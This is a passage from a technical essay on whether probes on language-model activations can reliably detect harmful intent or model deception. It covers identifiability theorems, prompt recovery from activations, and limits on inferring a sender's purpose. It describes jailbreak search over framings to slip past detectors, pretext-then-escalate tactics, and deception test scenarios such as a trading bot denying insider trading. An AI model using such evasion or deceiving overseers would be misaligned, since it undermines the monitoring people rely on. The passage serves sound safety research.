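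Lachapelle and colleagues tested this on pictures of two balls at varying heights, leaving out pictures with both balls in the upper half. On a scale where 100 means a perfect match with the true heights, an additive model scored 91.5 and a non-additive one 70.6. For the missing pictures, the scores were 89.5 and 73.7. The additive model did worse when the training combinations formed separate, unconnected regions. They stress that separating the factors on the training data doesn't guarantee correct behaviour elsewhere, and that some restriction such as additivity is also necessary.

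For categories, Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, use a more flexible assumption. Applied to an activation $x$ from a prompt with goal $a$ and framing $b$, it is

$$p(x\mid a,b)\propto \exp\big(-E_1(x,a)-E_2(x,b)\big).$$

The goal and the framing each have their own term, and no term depends on both. With two goals and two framings, three of the four combinations are then enough, because

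$$\log p(x\mid 1,1)=\log p(x\mid 1,0)+\log p(x\mid 0,1)-\log p(x\mid 0,0)+\text{constant}.$$

In larger tables, two observed combinations are connected if they share a goal or a framing. If all the observed combinations form a single connected cluster, they determine the whole table. If they form separate clusters, each cluster determines only the combinations of its own goals with its own framings. The two-group dataset has two clusters, so even with this assumption, we can't infer what a harmful goal in a plain framing looks like.

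With 100 goals and 100 framings, 199 well-chosen combinations out of 10,000 are enough to connect them all in one cluster, such as every goal in a plain framing and one of the goals in every framing. GoalFrameBench has a similar structure if we count its bare statements as one framing. The bare statements connect all the goals, and each other framing joins the cluster through any goal it appears with. If goals and framings vary independently, 922 randomly sampled prompts are enough to include every goal and every framing, and they also form a single cluster with about 98% probability.

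Additivity may fail for exactly the prompts that matter. In Farzam and colleagues' account of jailbreaks, the framing multiplies the goal's payoffs. Suppose an activation entry tracks the resulting total, with Gaussian noise of fixed size. In their model with the payoffs used earlier, a harmless request averages 1 in either framing, and a harmful request in a plain framing averages −1. The additive assumption then predicts $-1+1-1=-1$ for the harmful request in a fictional framing. The actual average is 0.4, which is why the model complies.

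Mahajan and colleagues also measured the effect of a missing combination by removing one at a time from the training data. They report a classifier's accuracy on the combination it handles worst, averaged over which combination was removed. MultiNLI contains sentence pairs for natural language inference, and CivilComments contains online comments labelled toxic or not.

| Dataset and method | Nothing removed | One combination removed |
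|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, ordinary training | 68.0% | 7.5% |
| MultiNLI, Mahajan and colleagues' method | 74.7% | 58.7% |
| CivilComments, ordinary training | 61.0% | 55.9% |
| CivilComments, Mahajan and colleagues' method | 70.0% | 67.9% |

The method learns to predict both attributes and then adjusts the classifier for combinations it has not seen. Applying it to a harm probe would require labels for the framing as well as the goal. The results suggest that a developer who has those labels should use them, although the benefit varies widely between datasets.

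*Learning by Analogy* (2025) gives a different condition, which allows a new combination to be learned from several old ones. For each latent variable, a single combination in the training data must cover the possible values of everything that directly influences it. For a variable that depends only on the goal, any training prompt with that goal is enough, but a variable that depends on both goal and framing needs a training combination that covers both.

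### Senders choose their wording

All these results are less reassuring because missing combinations don't turn up at random. People who want to get past a detector choose their framing, and they can keep trying until something works. Suppose a probe misses a certain harmful goal in 2.5% of possible framings. Someone who tries 20 framings, each picked independently at random, has about a 40% chance of getting through at least once, and with 100 tries the chance is about 92%. PAIR, the source of GoalFrameBench's harmful starting prompts, automates this kind of search against a language model's refusals.

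The search also changes which combinations of goal and framing the detector receives. If the detector has learned to flag harmful goals in fictional and expert framings, senders have a reason to switch to other framings, for which its training data may contain only harmless goals. The share of harmful prompts it catches in a test set drawn from the old combinations is weak evidence of how well it will do after they switch.

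Developers can write the missing combinations themselves, and they may not need many. Sevi and Laulainen show that if the gap involves $r$ unknown quantities, $m$ well-chosen joint measurements can reduce the expected squared error to roughly $\sigma^2r/m$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the measurement noise. They advise choosing experiments by looking first at what the data leave undetermined, and only then at where the model is uncertain. This is good advice for probes too, because the framing encoder in the two-group example classifies a plainly worded harmful request as harmless with complete confidence, so a developer who labels only the prompts with borderline scores would miss the mistake.

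But $r$ grows with the number of framings unless something like additivity holds, and nobody can list all the framings that senders might invent. Mahajan and colleagues' theorem covers new combinations of goals and framings that have each appeared in training, but not a framing that first appears after deployment.

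## Invertibility, from purpose to text to activations

Even a dataset with every combination of goal and framing would not satisfy the content-style theorem by itself. The theorem also requires a smooth, invertible mixing function, which for prompts has two stages. A sender with some purpose, goal and framing, written together as $z$, types a text $t=w(z)$, and the language model computes an activation $x=a(t)$ from it:

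$$f(z)=a(w(z)).$$

$f$ is invertible only if both of its stages are. The case that the step from text to activations is invertible is surprisingly strong, but the step from purpose to text cannot be inverted.

### From text to activations

*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that different prompts almost surely produce different last-token activations in a language model. This holds even though the last token's activation is a single vector, however long the prompt is, and several of the operations that produce it can map different inputs to the same output.

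The theorem covers decoder-only transformers, the kind of network behind most chatbots, with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. It assumes that every component is real-analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes it near every point. It also assumes that the initial weights are drawn from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and that training takes finitely many gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Under these assumptions, with probability one, no two prompts have the same last-token activation in the final layer.

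The proof works the same way as in a toy network with a single weight $\theta$, where prompts A and B have activations $\theta^2$ and $2\theta$. These are equal only if $\theta$ is 0 or 2, which has zero probability when $\theta$ is drawn from a Gaussian. In a real transformer, the squared distance between the activations of any two different prompts is a real-analytic function of the weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. It is not zero everywhere, because some setting of the weights separates the two prompts, for instance one where an attention head copies the first token where they differ to the last position. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the set of weights that make any pair collide also has no volume.

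Training could in principle undo this. In the toy model, if the loss is $(\theta-2)^2/2$, one gradient step of size 1 moves every starting weight to exactly 2, where the prompts collide. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that, with a transformer's usual loss, the training steps their theorem allows can't map a region of positive volume to a set of zero volume.

*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the argument to the intermediate layers, where many probes operate. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension to the model's output probabilities.

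All of this treats weights and activations as real numbers. On an actual computer, injectivity fails for long prompts because there are more possible prompts than possible activations. In a 16-bit format, the 4,096 entries of an activation in Llama-3.1-8B allow at most $2^{65{,}536}$ possible values. Each token is one of about 128,000, or almost 17 bits, so 3,900 tokens are enough for the possible prompts to outnumber the possible activations. Nearly all of those prompts are gibberish, though, and collisions among prompts that people write could still be extremely rare.

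Searches haven't found two different texts with identical activations. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the activations of 100,000 texts from sources such as Wikipedia and code repositories, about 5 billion pairs, in six language models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer, 0.129 in the middle layer and 0.620 in the last. They also took the ten prompts with the closest activations, appended every possible next token to each, and compared the results. For Gemma3-1B, this made about 343 billion pairs, and none had identical activations.

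### Recovering the prompt

Nikolaou and colleagues also present an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a prompt from its activations. In a decoder-only model, the activation at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position, so SIPIT can work from left to right. It tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the first activation, then does the same for each later token, keeping the ones it has already found. For a 20-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000, this takes at most a million checks, although there are about $10^{94}$ possible prompts. SIPIT uses gradients to order the candidates. On GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, it recovered all 100 test prompts exactly, in 28 seconds on average.

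However, SIPIT needs the activation at every position, and a probe often gets only the last one. The theorem implies that the last activation alone determines the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave for future work how to recover the prompt from it efficiently.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, use a slower method that also needs the activations at every position. It adjusts a continuous vector until it reproduces the activation at a position, then searches for a real token nearby. On 10-token prompts in GPT-2 Small, it recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly. With 10,000 candidate tokens per position instead of 2,000, and twice as many optimisation steps, it recovered 97.5%. They credit the larger number of candidates, but the extra steps probably account for much of the improvement, since a test with the extra steps and only 2,000 candidates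 recovered about 84%.

The errors were mostly on common words and punctuation, such as "the" and commas, whose input vectors lie close together. When Słowikowski and Majewski fed the recovered tokens back into the model, correctly recovered prompts reproduced the activations almost perfectly. Prompts with a mistake gave a total mismatch about ten orders of magnitude larger by the end of the sequence, so the errors don't mean that the activations lose small words.

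### Distinct activations are not enough

The content-style theorem requires much more than this. It assumes that the latent factors vary continuously, so the observations form a smooth surface with one dimension per factor, as von Kügelgen and colleagues note. But there are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so their activations are isolated points. To prove that the encoder's output doesn't depend on style, the theorem's proof changes the style very slightly and tracks how the output changes. Prompts don't allow such small changes, because the smallest possible edit replaces, adds or removes a whole token.

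Strictly speaking, the theorem's conditions can't all hold for prompts. If theatricality is a real number, it has infinitely many levels, but there are only finitely many prompts, so some prompt must correspond to more than one level. Treating goals and framings as categories avoids the contradiction, but a developer would then need a different theorem, such as one of those for discrete concepts that don't require invertibility.

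Injectivity also guarantees no particular distance between activations. Two vectors that differ only in the twentieth decimal place are different. For a linear probe, distance matters because

$$|s(x)-s(x')|\le \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

Suppose the two closest prompts in Llama-3.1-8B had opposite labels, and we wanted the probe to give one a 95% probability of being harmful and the other 5%. Their scores would have to differ by about 5.9. In the last layer, where the closest pair is 0.620 apart, $w$ would need a length of at least 9.5. In the first layer it would need a length of about 5,900, and the score of a probe with such large weights could change sharply with differences unrelated to harm.

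Von Strauss shows that if the closest two activations in a set are a distance $m$ apart, any disturbance that moves each activation by less than $m/2$ keeps them all distinct, while a larger one can make two of them identical. In the experiments, rounding every entry of the activations to one of 256 levels caused no collisions among the sampled prompts. With 16 levels, 1,713 pairs collided in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions after a similarly coarse rounding of the model's weights, but the activations still take finely spaced values in that case.

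Von Strauss also reports that the distance between activations per differing token shrinks as prompts get longer. This doesn't show that one suspicious phrase is harder to detect in a long document, because the measurement used random pairs of texts. Such pairs differ at most positions, so the ratio would fall with length even if the distances themselves stayed the same. A better test would change one phrase in otherwise identical documents.

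The theorem also requires a smooth inverse, which is missing here. SIPIT finds a prompt by searching, and a point between two activations need not correspond to any prompt.

Finally, a probe may discard information before it computes a score. Averaging activations can merge prompts, just as 1 and 3 have the same average as 2 and 2. A small network with ReLU units, which output zero for every negative input, can merge whole regions of activation space. But projecting all the activations onto one random direction keeps them distinct with probability one, because two activations merge only if the direction is exactly perpendicular to their difference. A single number can therefore identify the whole prompt in theory, but a 16-bit number has at most 65,536 values, too few to distinguish the 100,000 texts in the collision search.

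### Every label is decodable

Injectivity also limits what we can learn from a successful probe. If each prompt has its own activation, every label that depends only on the text is a function of the activation. Such labels include whether the prompt asks for something harmful, whether it has an even number of letters, and the result of a coin toss assigned to it. A large enough lookup table could decode any of them. So if some probe can decode harmfulness, that shows very little about how the model represents it.

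Nikolaou and colleagues see injectivity as a sound foundation for probing, because missing information can't be the reason a probe fails. They are right about failures, but if the information is always present, a probe's success is also less impressive.

Requiring a probe to be linear doesn't stop it from fitting arbitrary labels on a small training set. A linear probe with 4,096 weights and an offset can fit any labelling of 4,097 prompts, unless their activations happen to be affinely dependent. Perfect accuracy on a few hundred training prompts is therefore no evidence that the probe detects harmful intent. Accuracy on new prompts is much better evidence, because a probe fitted to random labels would do no better than chance on them, though a probe that relies on a feature merely correlated with harmful intent could still do well.

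The problem extends to claims about which algorithm a network runs. Researchers test such a claim by copying part of the network's internal state from one input into its run on another, then checking whether the output changes as it would under that algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) considers tests in which the researcher can first transform the internal state with any invertible function. It proves that any network can then match any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions, one of which is that different inputs have different internal states. In the paper's experiments, even language models with random weights passed such a test perfectly on a task that requires working out which of two people a sentence is about to name.

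As training progressed in those experiments, however, simpler transformations were enough for a perfect match. This suggests that the useful evidence is how simple a successful probe can be, but Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

### From purpose to text

Suppose 1,000 people send the same prompt, and 10 of them mean harm. Any function of the text gives all 1,000 the same score. A detector can flag everyone, including the 990 innocent people, or it can flag no one. If it flags 100 at random, it will catch one of the 10 on average. Its expected precision is 1% whenever it flags anyone. A larger language model or a better probe can't raise that, because the text doesn't distinguish the 10 from the other 990.

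A detector can do better across different prompts, since some texts come from harmful senders more often than others. But for 50% precision, at least half of the senders of the texts it flags must mean harm, so it misses harmful senders who ask common questions.

In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe how OpenAI, where they worked, changed its approach to dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. In one example, a prompt in dry technical language asks for the electrical details needed to ignite a pyrogen, a material common in fireworks, from a distance. A second prompt says "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance" and then asks for the same details. OpenAI's o3 model answered the technical version in full and refused the plainer one. A fireworks technician or a bomber could have written either prompt.

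For their evaluation, Yuan and colleagues had a model sort prompts into benign, dual-use and malicious "using only the prompt". Here, a malicious prompt is one whose text states or strongly implies a harmful purpose. A probe could reproduce these labels perfectly and still miss every sender who doesn't reveal their harmful purpose.

OpenAI's solution was to make less depend on the sender's intent and more on the answer. In safe-completion training, which it used for GPT-5, the reward for an answer to a safety-related prompt is

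$$r=h\cdot s,$$

where $h$ measures helpfulness and $s$ measures compliance with the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. A detailed answer that seriously violates the policy has $s=0$ and earns nothing, however helpful it is. If a safe overview has $h=0.6$ and a bare refusal has $h=0.1$, the overview earns six times as much.

In a controlled comparison, human reviewers rated 90% of answers safe after safe-completion training and 87% after training on refusals. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of cases and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of the unsafe answers from GPT-5's reasoning version had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's, although those two models differ in more than their safety training.

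This approach is better suited to a classifier, because the text of an answer determines whether it gives dangerous instructions but doesn't determine the sender's purpose. But the 10 harmful senders and the other 990 all get the same kind of answer, so the 990 may get less detail than they could safely use. Intent still matters when the user reveals it. OpenAI's policy calls for a refusal if somebody announces a plan to blow up a building, even if the information requested is otherwise allowed. Wording can still matter too. In the *OpenSafeIntent* tests, some models looked safe on average but changed their behaviour after minor paraphrases.

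Information from outside the prompt can help identify a user's purpose. The model normally processes earlier messages in a conversation, so a probe can use them. Yuan and colleagues note that jailbreakers often start from a respectable pretext, such as coursework, and then push for exact quantities or working code, a pattern that the last message alone may not show. Account data, such as a record of past violations, usually isn't in the text, so a probe can't read it from the activations. A developer can still combine it with the probe's score.

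Suppose a warning sign in the conversation history applies to 8 of the 10 harmful senders and to 4% of the other 990, or about 40 people. Flagging everyone with the sign gives a precision of 8 in 48, or about 17%, which is far better than 1%, but five out of six flagged people are still innocent. If the account data provide a second sign that is equally good and independent of the first, requiring both raises precision to about 80% but misses more than a third of the harmful senders.

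Real warning signs are unlikely to be independent, and a careful attacker can open a new account and start a fresh conversation. Extra data can make purpose easier to guess, but it doesn't make the mapping invertible, because two people with different purposes can still send the same prompt and have the same history and equally unremarkable accounts.

### The model's own aim

The content-style theorem doesn't cover a probe for whether the model itself is trying to deceive someone, because the theorem is about latent factors that produce the data. The sender's purpose helps to cause the prompt, whereas the model's aim, if it has one, arises while the network processes the prompt.

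With fixed weights, a model's aim depends on the text so far, so an activation that determines the text also determines the aim. The main obstacle is that nobody knows how to hold the aim fixed while changing everything else. A developer can write two prompts with the same goal, but can't choose the aim the network computes from each. Suppose a model deceives people only when nothing in the prompt suggests a test. If only one prompt in a pair looks like a test, the model's aim differs between them. If the two prompts in every pair match in this respect, then whether they look like a test becomes part of the content the pairs share.

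An aim that the model has on every prompt would be even harder to find this way, because we couldn't compare the model's activations with and without the aim. Comparing the model with another that lacks the aim doesn't satisfy the theorem either, since the other model has a different mixing function.

Applying the theorem inside the network, with the aim as a latent factor behind the activations in later layers, would require knowing what the probe was supposed to reveal. A positive pair would then consist of two runs with the same aim, and to arrange that, a researcher would need to know which internal states correspond to that aim.

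Developers of deception probes therefore rely on labelled examples. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that good examples don't yet exist. Their paper focuses on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may only be following a reflex, without trying to make Alice believe anything false.

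Role-play makes labelling harder still. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) and others have studied deception detection with a scenario in which the model plays a stock-trading bot. The bot receives an inside tip that company policy forbids it to use. If it trades on the tip, its manager asks whether it had inside information. A denial looks like deception, but the model may be treating the scene as fiction and not trying to fool the real user.

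Smith and colleagues found signs of this in a similar test. Gemini 2.5 Pro, playing a secret service agent who hides a security breach from the President, described its posture and gaze as if writing a story. When they asked who would write prompts like those in this test collection, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

Even a deliberately wrong answer may not be deceptive. In another test, a user asked a multiple-choice question about viruses and said the correct answer would help build a biological weapon. Gemma 3 often chose a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. A labeller who looked only at the letter would call this deception.

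A prompt can also change what the model seems to believe. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to talk Gemini out of the claim. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. "I am Qwen" may therefore be a sincere mistake when the instructions state it as fact. If that mistake is labeled a lie, a probe that correctly scores it as honest is counted as wrong.

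Behaviour alone often can't settle such cases. The trading bot's denial is equally consistent with a model that believes the scene is real and wants to hide the trade, and with one that believes the scene is fiction and wants to play its part well. Testing the model in related situations can narrow the possibilities. But Smith and colleagues think there may be no fact about exactly which beliefs and goals a model has, whereas an identifiability theorem assumes there is a true value to recover.

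They also consider some ways around the labelling problem. Labels based on the model's written reasoning work well when the model writes out a plan to deceive, but they mark any deception it leaves unwritten as honest, so a probe may learn to detect only talk of deception. Looking for statements the model believes to be false gives researchers more examples, but they still have to establish what the model believes.

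Smith and colleagues leave open the possibility that a probe trained on role-play or reflexes would also work on strategic deception, but nobody can check this without reliable examples of strategic deception. For the probe to work there, all these cases would probably have to share some internal mechanism, and Smith and colleagues expect simple reflexes to have special-purpose mechanisms. A probe trained on the model that misleads anyone named Alice may learn to recognise only that reflex.

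## Identifiability theorems about language models

The content-style theorem assumes an invertible function from goals and framings to activations, which prompts don't provide. Another group of theorems starts from next-token prediction, whose form restricts what the last layer can look like, whatever process produced the text.

### Different activations, same predictions

Let $f(x)$ be the activation at the end of a text $x$, just before the model's final linear step. It has $d$ entries. The model also stores a vector $g(y)$ of the same length for every token $y$, and predicts

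$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y')\big)}.$$

Now take any invertible matrix $M$. Replace $f(x)$ by $Mf(x)$, and $g(y)$ by $M^{-\top}g(y)$, where $M^{-\top}$ is the inverse of the transpose of $M$. Every prediction stays the same, because

$$(Mf)\cdot(M^{-\top}g)=f^\top M^\top M^{-\top}g=f\cdot g.$$

A linear probe with weights $w$ gives every text the same score after this change if its weights become $M^{-\top}w$. But the probe's direction and the angles between activations can change. For example, suppose activations have two entries and $M$ triples the first. The activations $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, which were at right angles, become $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$, with a cosine similarity of 0.8. A probe with weights $(1,1)$ needs the new weights $(1/3,1)$ to keep its scores the same, and the first activation then scores 2 both before and after the change.

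The simplest method for building a probe, subtracting the average harmless activation from the average harmful one, is sensitive to how the activations are scaled. If the difference is $(1,1)$, the probe gives an activation $(f_1,f_2)$ the score $f_1+f_2$. Tripling the first coordinate of every activation changes the difference to $(3,1)$ and the score to $9f_1+f_2$, which may rank prompts differently. An equally good linear probe still exists, but this method may not find it.

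Roeder, Metz and Kingma showed in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) that, under a "diversity condition", two models with identical predictions can differ only by such a matrix. Call the second model's functions $f'$ and $g'$. The proof compares two tokens, $y_1$ and $y_0$. The ratio of their probabilities is the same in both models, and the sums in the denominators cancel, so

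$$\big(g(y_1)-g(y_0)\big)\cdot f(x)=\big(g'(y_1)-g'(y_0)\big)\cdot f'(x).$$

If the columns of matrices $L$ and $L'$ are the differences between token vectors in $d$ such equations, then $L^\top f(x)=L'^\top f'(x)$. If both matrices are invertible, $f'(x)$ is a fixed invertible matrix times $f(x)$.

The diversity condition requires pairs of tokens that make both matrices invertible, which takes at least $d+1$ tokens. Llama-3.1-8B has about 128,000 tokens and $d = 4{,}096$, so it has more than enough tokens. A safety classifier whose only outputs are "harmful" and "harmless" can meet the condition only if its last layer has a single entry.

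Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. As they expected, activations from the last layer were more linearly related across models than those from three earlier layers. The four models don't make identical predictions, so the theorem didn't guarantee this result.

The theorem compares two models and doesn't involve latent factors behind the text. If a linear probe on one model's last layer detects harmful goals, some linear probe on the other model's last layer does too. This isn't specific to harmful goals, since the same is true of a probe that detects full stops.

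### Linear properties that hold in all models or none

Roeder and colleagues' theorem applies only to models with the same $d$ that satisfy the diversity condition. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) removes both restrictions. Suppose a model's activations have three entries, but the third entry of $g(y)$ is the same for every token. The third entry of the activation then adds the same amount to every token's score, so it doesn't affect the predictions. One model might store harmfulness in that entry, another might store noise there, and a third might have activations with only two entries, yet all three could make identical predictions.

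Marconato and colleagues prove that two models make identical predictions exactly when an invertible linear map relates the parts of their activations that affect predictions. They call this relation extended linear equivalence. The remaining parts can differ in any way.

They then ask which linear properties equivalent models must share. Suppose we follow a prompt $s$ with a question $q$, such as "Is this request harmful?", and let $u=g(\text{yes})-g(\text{no})$. The model's log-odds of answering "yes" are $u\cdot f(s,q)$. Suppose also that, for every prompt, adding the question changes the activation in a linear way, so that $f(s,q)=Af(s)+a$. Then

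$$\log\frac{p(\text{yes}\mid s,q)}{p(\text{no}\mid s,q)}=(A^\top u)\cdot f(s)+u\cdot a.$$

The right-hand side is a linear probe on the prompt alone that predicts how the model would answer the question. Marconato and colleagues show that if one model has this property, and the property involves only the parts of the activations that affect predictions, then every model with identical predictions has it too. The theorem doesn't establish that any real model has the property, which has to be tested experimentally.

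This result is more meaningful than the transfer of an arbitrary probe because it ties the score to a question in plain language. But the score tracks the model's answer, which may be wrong. If a jailbreak's cover story would lead the model to answer "no", the probe gives the prompt a low score.

Both theorems also cover only the last layer, whereas many probes use middle layers. A network could transform its middle activations, even nonlinearly, without changing its output, as long as later layers undid the change. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, call identifiability for middle layers an open problem.

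Real models may be more alike than these theorems require. In many language models, the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is roughly parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". Extended linear equivalence preserves such parallels only within the part of the space that affects predictions, but researchers see them in plots of the whole space. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the diversity condition may hold for these models, or that architecture and training favour simpler solutions.

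### Models that almost agree

Two separately trained models never make exactly the same predictions, so a useful theorem has to apply to models whose predictions differ slightly. This difference is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, weighting each outcome by its probability under the first model. Nielsen and colleagues proved that two models can have a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero even when no linear map relates their activations.

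In this construction, each input's activation points roughly towards the vector for its correct label. The second model shuffles the labels' positions, and the activations move with them. If the label vectors are long enough, both models give the correct label nearly all the probability, so their predictions almost match. The positions mainly affect how the tiny remaining probability is divided among the wrong labels.

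When Nielsen and colleagues lengthened the label vectors from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The linear similarity between the two models' activations never rose above 0.001, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

They also trained image classifiers with two-entry activations on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. One model placed the trucks between the cars and the ships, and another placed them between the cars and the horses. The models had almost the same test loss, but their linear similarity was only 0.55, so equally accurate models can arrange their activations differently. The KL divergence between the two was about 1.1, so the experiment doesn't show that this happens in practice when models make nearly identical predictions.

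To restore a guarantee, Nielsen and colleagues use a distance that measures how much the two models' log-probabilities differ, after rescaling, in the worst case over nearly all labels. Unlike KL divergence, this distance gives full weight to unlikely outcomes. Suppose two models agree that a picture almost certainly shows a cat. One gives "dog" a probability of 0.001 and "ship" 0.000001, and the other swaps these two values. The KL divergence is only 0.007, but the log-probabilities of "dog" differ by 6.9.

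If the new distance is at most $\varepsilon$, and some further conditions hold, the dissimilarity between the models' representations is at most $2d\varepsilon$. This bound is informative only when it is below 1, which requires $\varepsilon<1/(2d)$. For the image classifiers that limit is 0.25, but the measured distance was about 1.55. For representations with 4,096 entries, the limit would be about 0.00012.

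*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) proves a related guarantee using differences in logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. The paper applies it to distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher. A student trained to minimise KL divergence can reproduce the teacher's predictions but lose concepts that a linear probe could read in the teacher. In tests on synthetic data and images, matching logits preserved those concepts better. Tsatsos's harm probes kept working on distilled language models, so the loss isn't inevitable, but developers should retest a probe after distillation even if the student's answers look the same.

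### Recovering concepts from filtered datasets

Some theorems also connect representations to the concepts behind the data. In *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) assume that a differentiable function maps a vector of latent factors $z$ to each observation, and that different vectors give different observations. A concept is a direction $a$ in the latent space, and an observation's value for the concept is $u=a\cdot z$.

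Instead of pairs, they use filtered datasets. To build one, start with a large collection and keep each example with a probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(b-u)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

so that most of the remaining examples have values near $b$. With a single concept, such as harmfulness, it's easy to see why this helps. Filter the same collection twice, with targets $b_1$ and $b_2$, and let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the resulting densities. For any example,

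$$\log\frac{p_1}{p_2}=\frac{(b_1-b_2)\,u}{\sigma^2}+\text{constant}.$$

A well-trained classifier that tells the two datasets apart estimates this log-ratio, so its output is harmfulness, apart from a scale and a shift.

The result still holds if harmful prompts in the original collection are more theatrical than harmless ones. Two prompts with the same harmfulness have the same chance of passing each filter, so framing cancels out of the ratio.

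The full theorem covers $n$ concepts at once and needs $n+2$ datasets, including the unfiltered one. Five concepts would take seven datasets, even if the data had a thousand latent factors. The concepts must be linearly independent, and the filters must vary enough to distinguish them. For instance, for every two concepts, some filter must use the first but not the second. The researcher doesn't need to know which concepts each filter used.

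Recovery up to a scale and a shift would be a better guarantee for a harm probe than recovery up to an arbitrary invertible function, because scaling and shifting can't bend the boundary between harmful and harmless goals. But the filters have to depend on harmfulness alone, so simply comparing AdvBench with Alpaca won't work, because they also differ in punctuation. Human ratings would cause a similar problem if theatrical wording made a request seem more harmful to the raters. The theorem also assumes continuous latent factors, which conflicts with the finite number of possible prompts, as it did for the content-style theorem.

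Rajendran and colleagues recovered concepts well from synthetic data, with $R^2$ between 0.94 and 0.99. Their experiment on a real language model tested steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations to change its behaviour. They tried to make LLaMA-7B answer multiple-choice questions from the TruthfulQA test more truthfully. Adding the average difference between activations for true and false answers raised accuracy from 25.7% to 28.8%, and their own method, which adapts the vector to each question, raised it to 29.5%. The experiment assumed that the model already represented truth linearly, so it doesn't test the theorem.

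Adding a probe's weight vector gave only 27.0%. The best direction for reading a concept need not be the best direction for changing it. In the algebra above, differences between activations transform with $M$, whereas probe weights transform with $M^{-\top}$.

### Concepts that the text may not reveal

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, drop the requirement that the text determine the concepts, and give a speaker's intent as an example of something that a sentence may not reveal. In their model the concepts $c$ are discrete and produce both the text so far, $x$, and the next token, $y$. Once the concepts are fixed, the text gives no further information about the next token. They conclude that when text and next token together make the concepts nearly certain,

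$$f(x)\approx A\log p(c\mid x)+b.$$

Here $\log p(c\mid x)$ is a list of log-probabilities, one for each combination of concept values, so the activation would encode the probability of a concept given the text. When the concept is the sender's purpose, this probability is a natural target, because the text can give at most a probability of that purpose.

The theorem needs two repairs, however. The first concerns its condition that a certain matrix is invertible. This condition can never hold, because each column of the matrix is the difference between two probability distributions, so the entries in each column sum to zero. The failure is harmless. The only information lost is a constant added to all the log-probabilities, which one can restore because probabilities sum to 1.

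The approximation itself is a bigger problem. Suppose, for example, that a single concept has two equally common values, there are two possible next tokens, and each value produces its own token 90% of the time. If the text makes the concept 99.9% certain, the log-odds of the matching token are about 2.2, and greater certainty can barely raise them. Liu and colleagues' formula drops a term about as large as the terms it keeps, so it gives 5.5, and its value grows without limit as the text becomes more informative.

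The formula is exact if each token reveals the concept by itself, as "yes" and "no" might after a direct question. Otherwise, the paper's other assumptions (with the matrix condition repaired) still imply that the activation and the probabilities determine each other, but the relation may be nonlinear. A nonlinear probe could then read the probability of a harmful goal from the activation, but a linear one might not.

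The matrix condition also requires about as many activation entries as there are combinations of concept values. Twelve yes-or-no concepts have 4,096 combinations, which is the number of activation entries in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Ordinary text surely involves more than twelve concepts.

Liu and colleagues tested a consequence of their theorem on models from the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek families. They used word pairs for 27 concepts, such as an adjective and its comparative, or a French word and its German equivalent, but did not include harmfulness. For each concept they computed a difference between activations and trained a linear classifier. Each classifier responded strongly to its own concept's difference and weakly to the other 26. They predicted this, but it's fairly weak evidence for the theorem, because a classifier trained on pairs should respond to the difference within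 those pairs, and two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually almost perpendicular anyway.

### Steering vectors that do the same thing

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that the behaviour a steering vector produces can't single out one direction. Researchers sometimes use such behaviour to support a claim about a direction. For example, if adding a "harmfulness" vector makes a model refuse harmless requests, they might take this as evidence that the vector captures how the model represents harm.

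Their argument uses a linear approximation. Let $J$ be the matrix that gives the change in the model's output scores for a small change in the activation. Adding $v$ changes the scores by roughly $Jv$. If some other vector $v_0$ has no effect, so that $Jv_0=0$, then

$$J(v+v_0)=Jv.$$

Adding any multiple of $v_0$ to $v$ therefore doesn't change its effect. But $J$ depends on the prompt, so this holds for every prompt only if the same $v_0$ has no effect on any of them. The proof doesn't show that such a vector exists in a real model.

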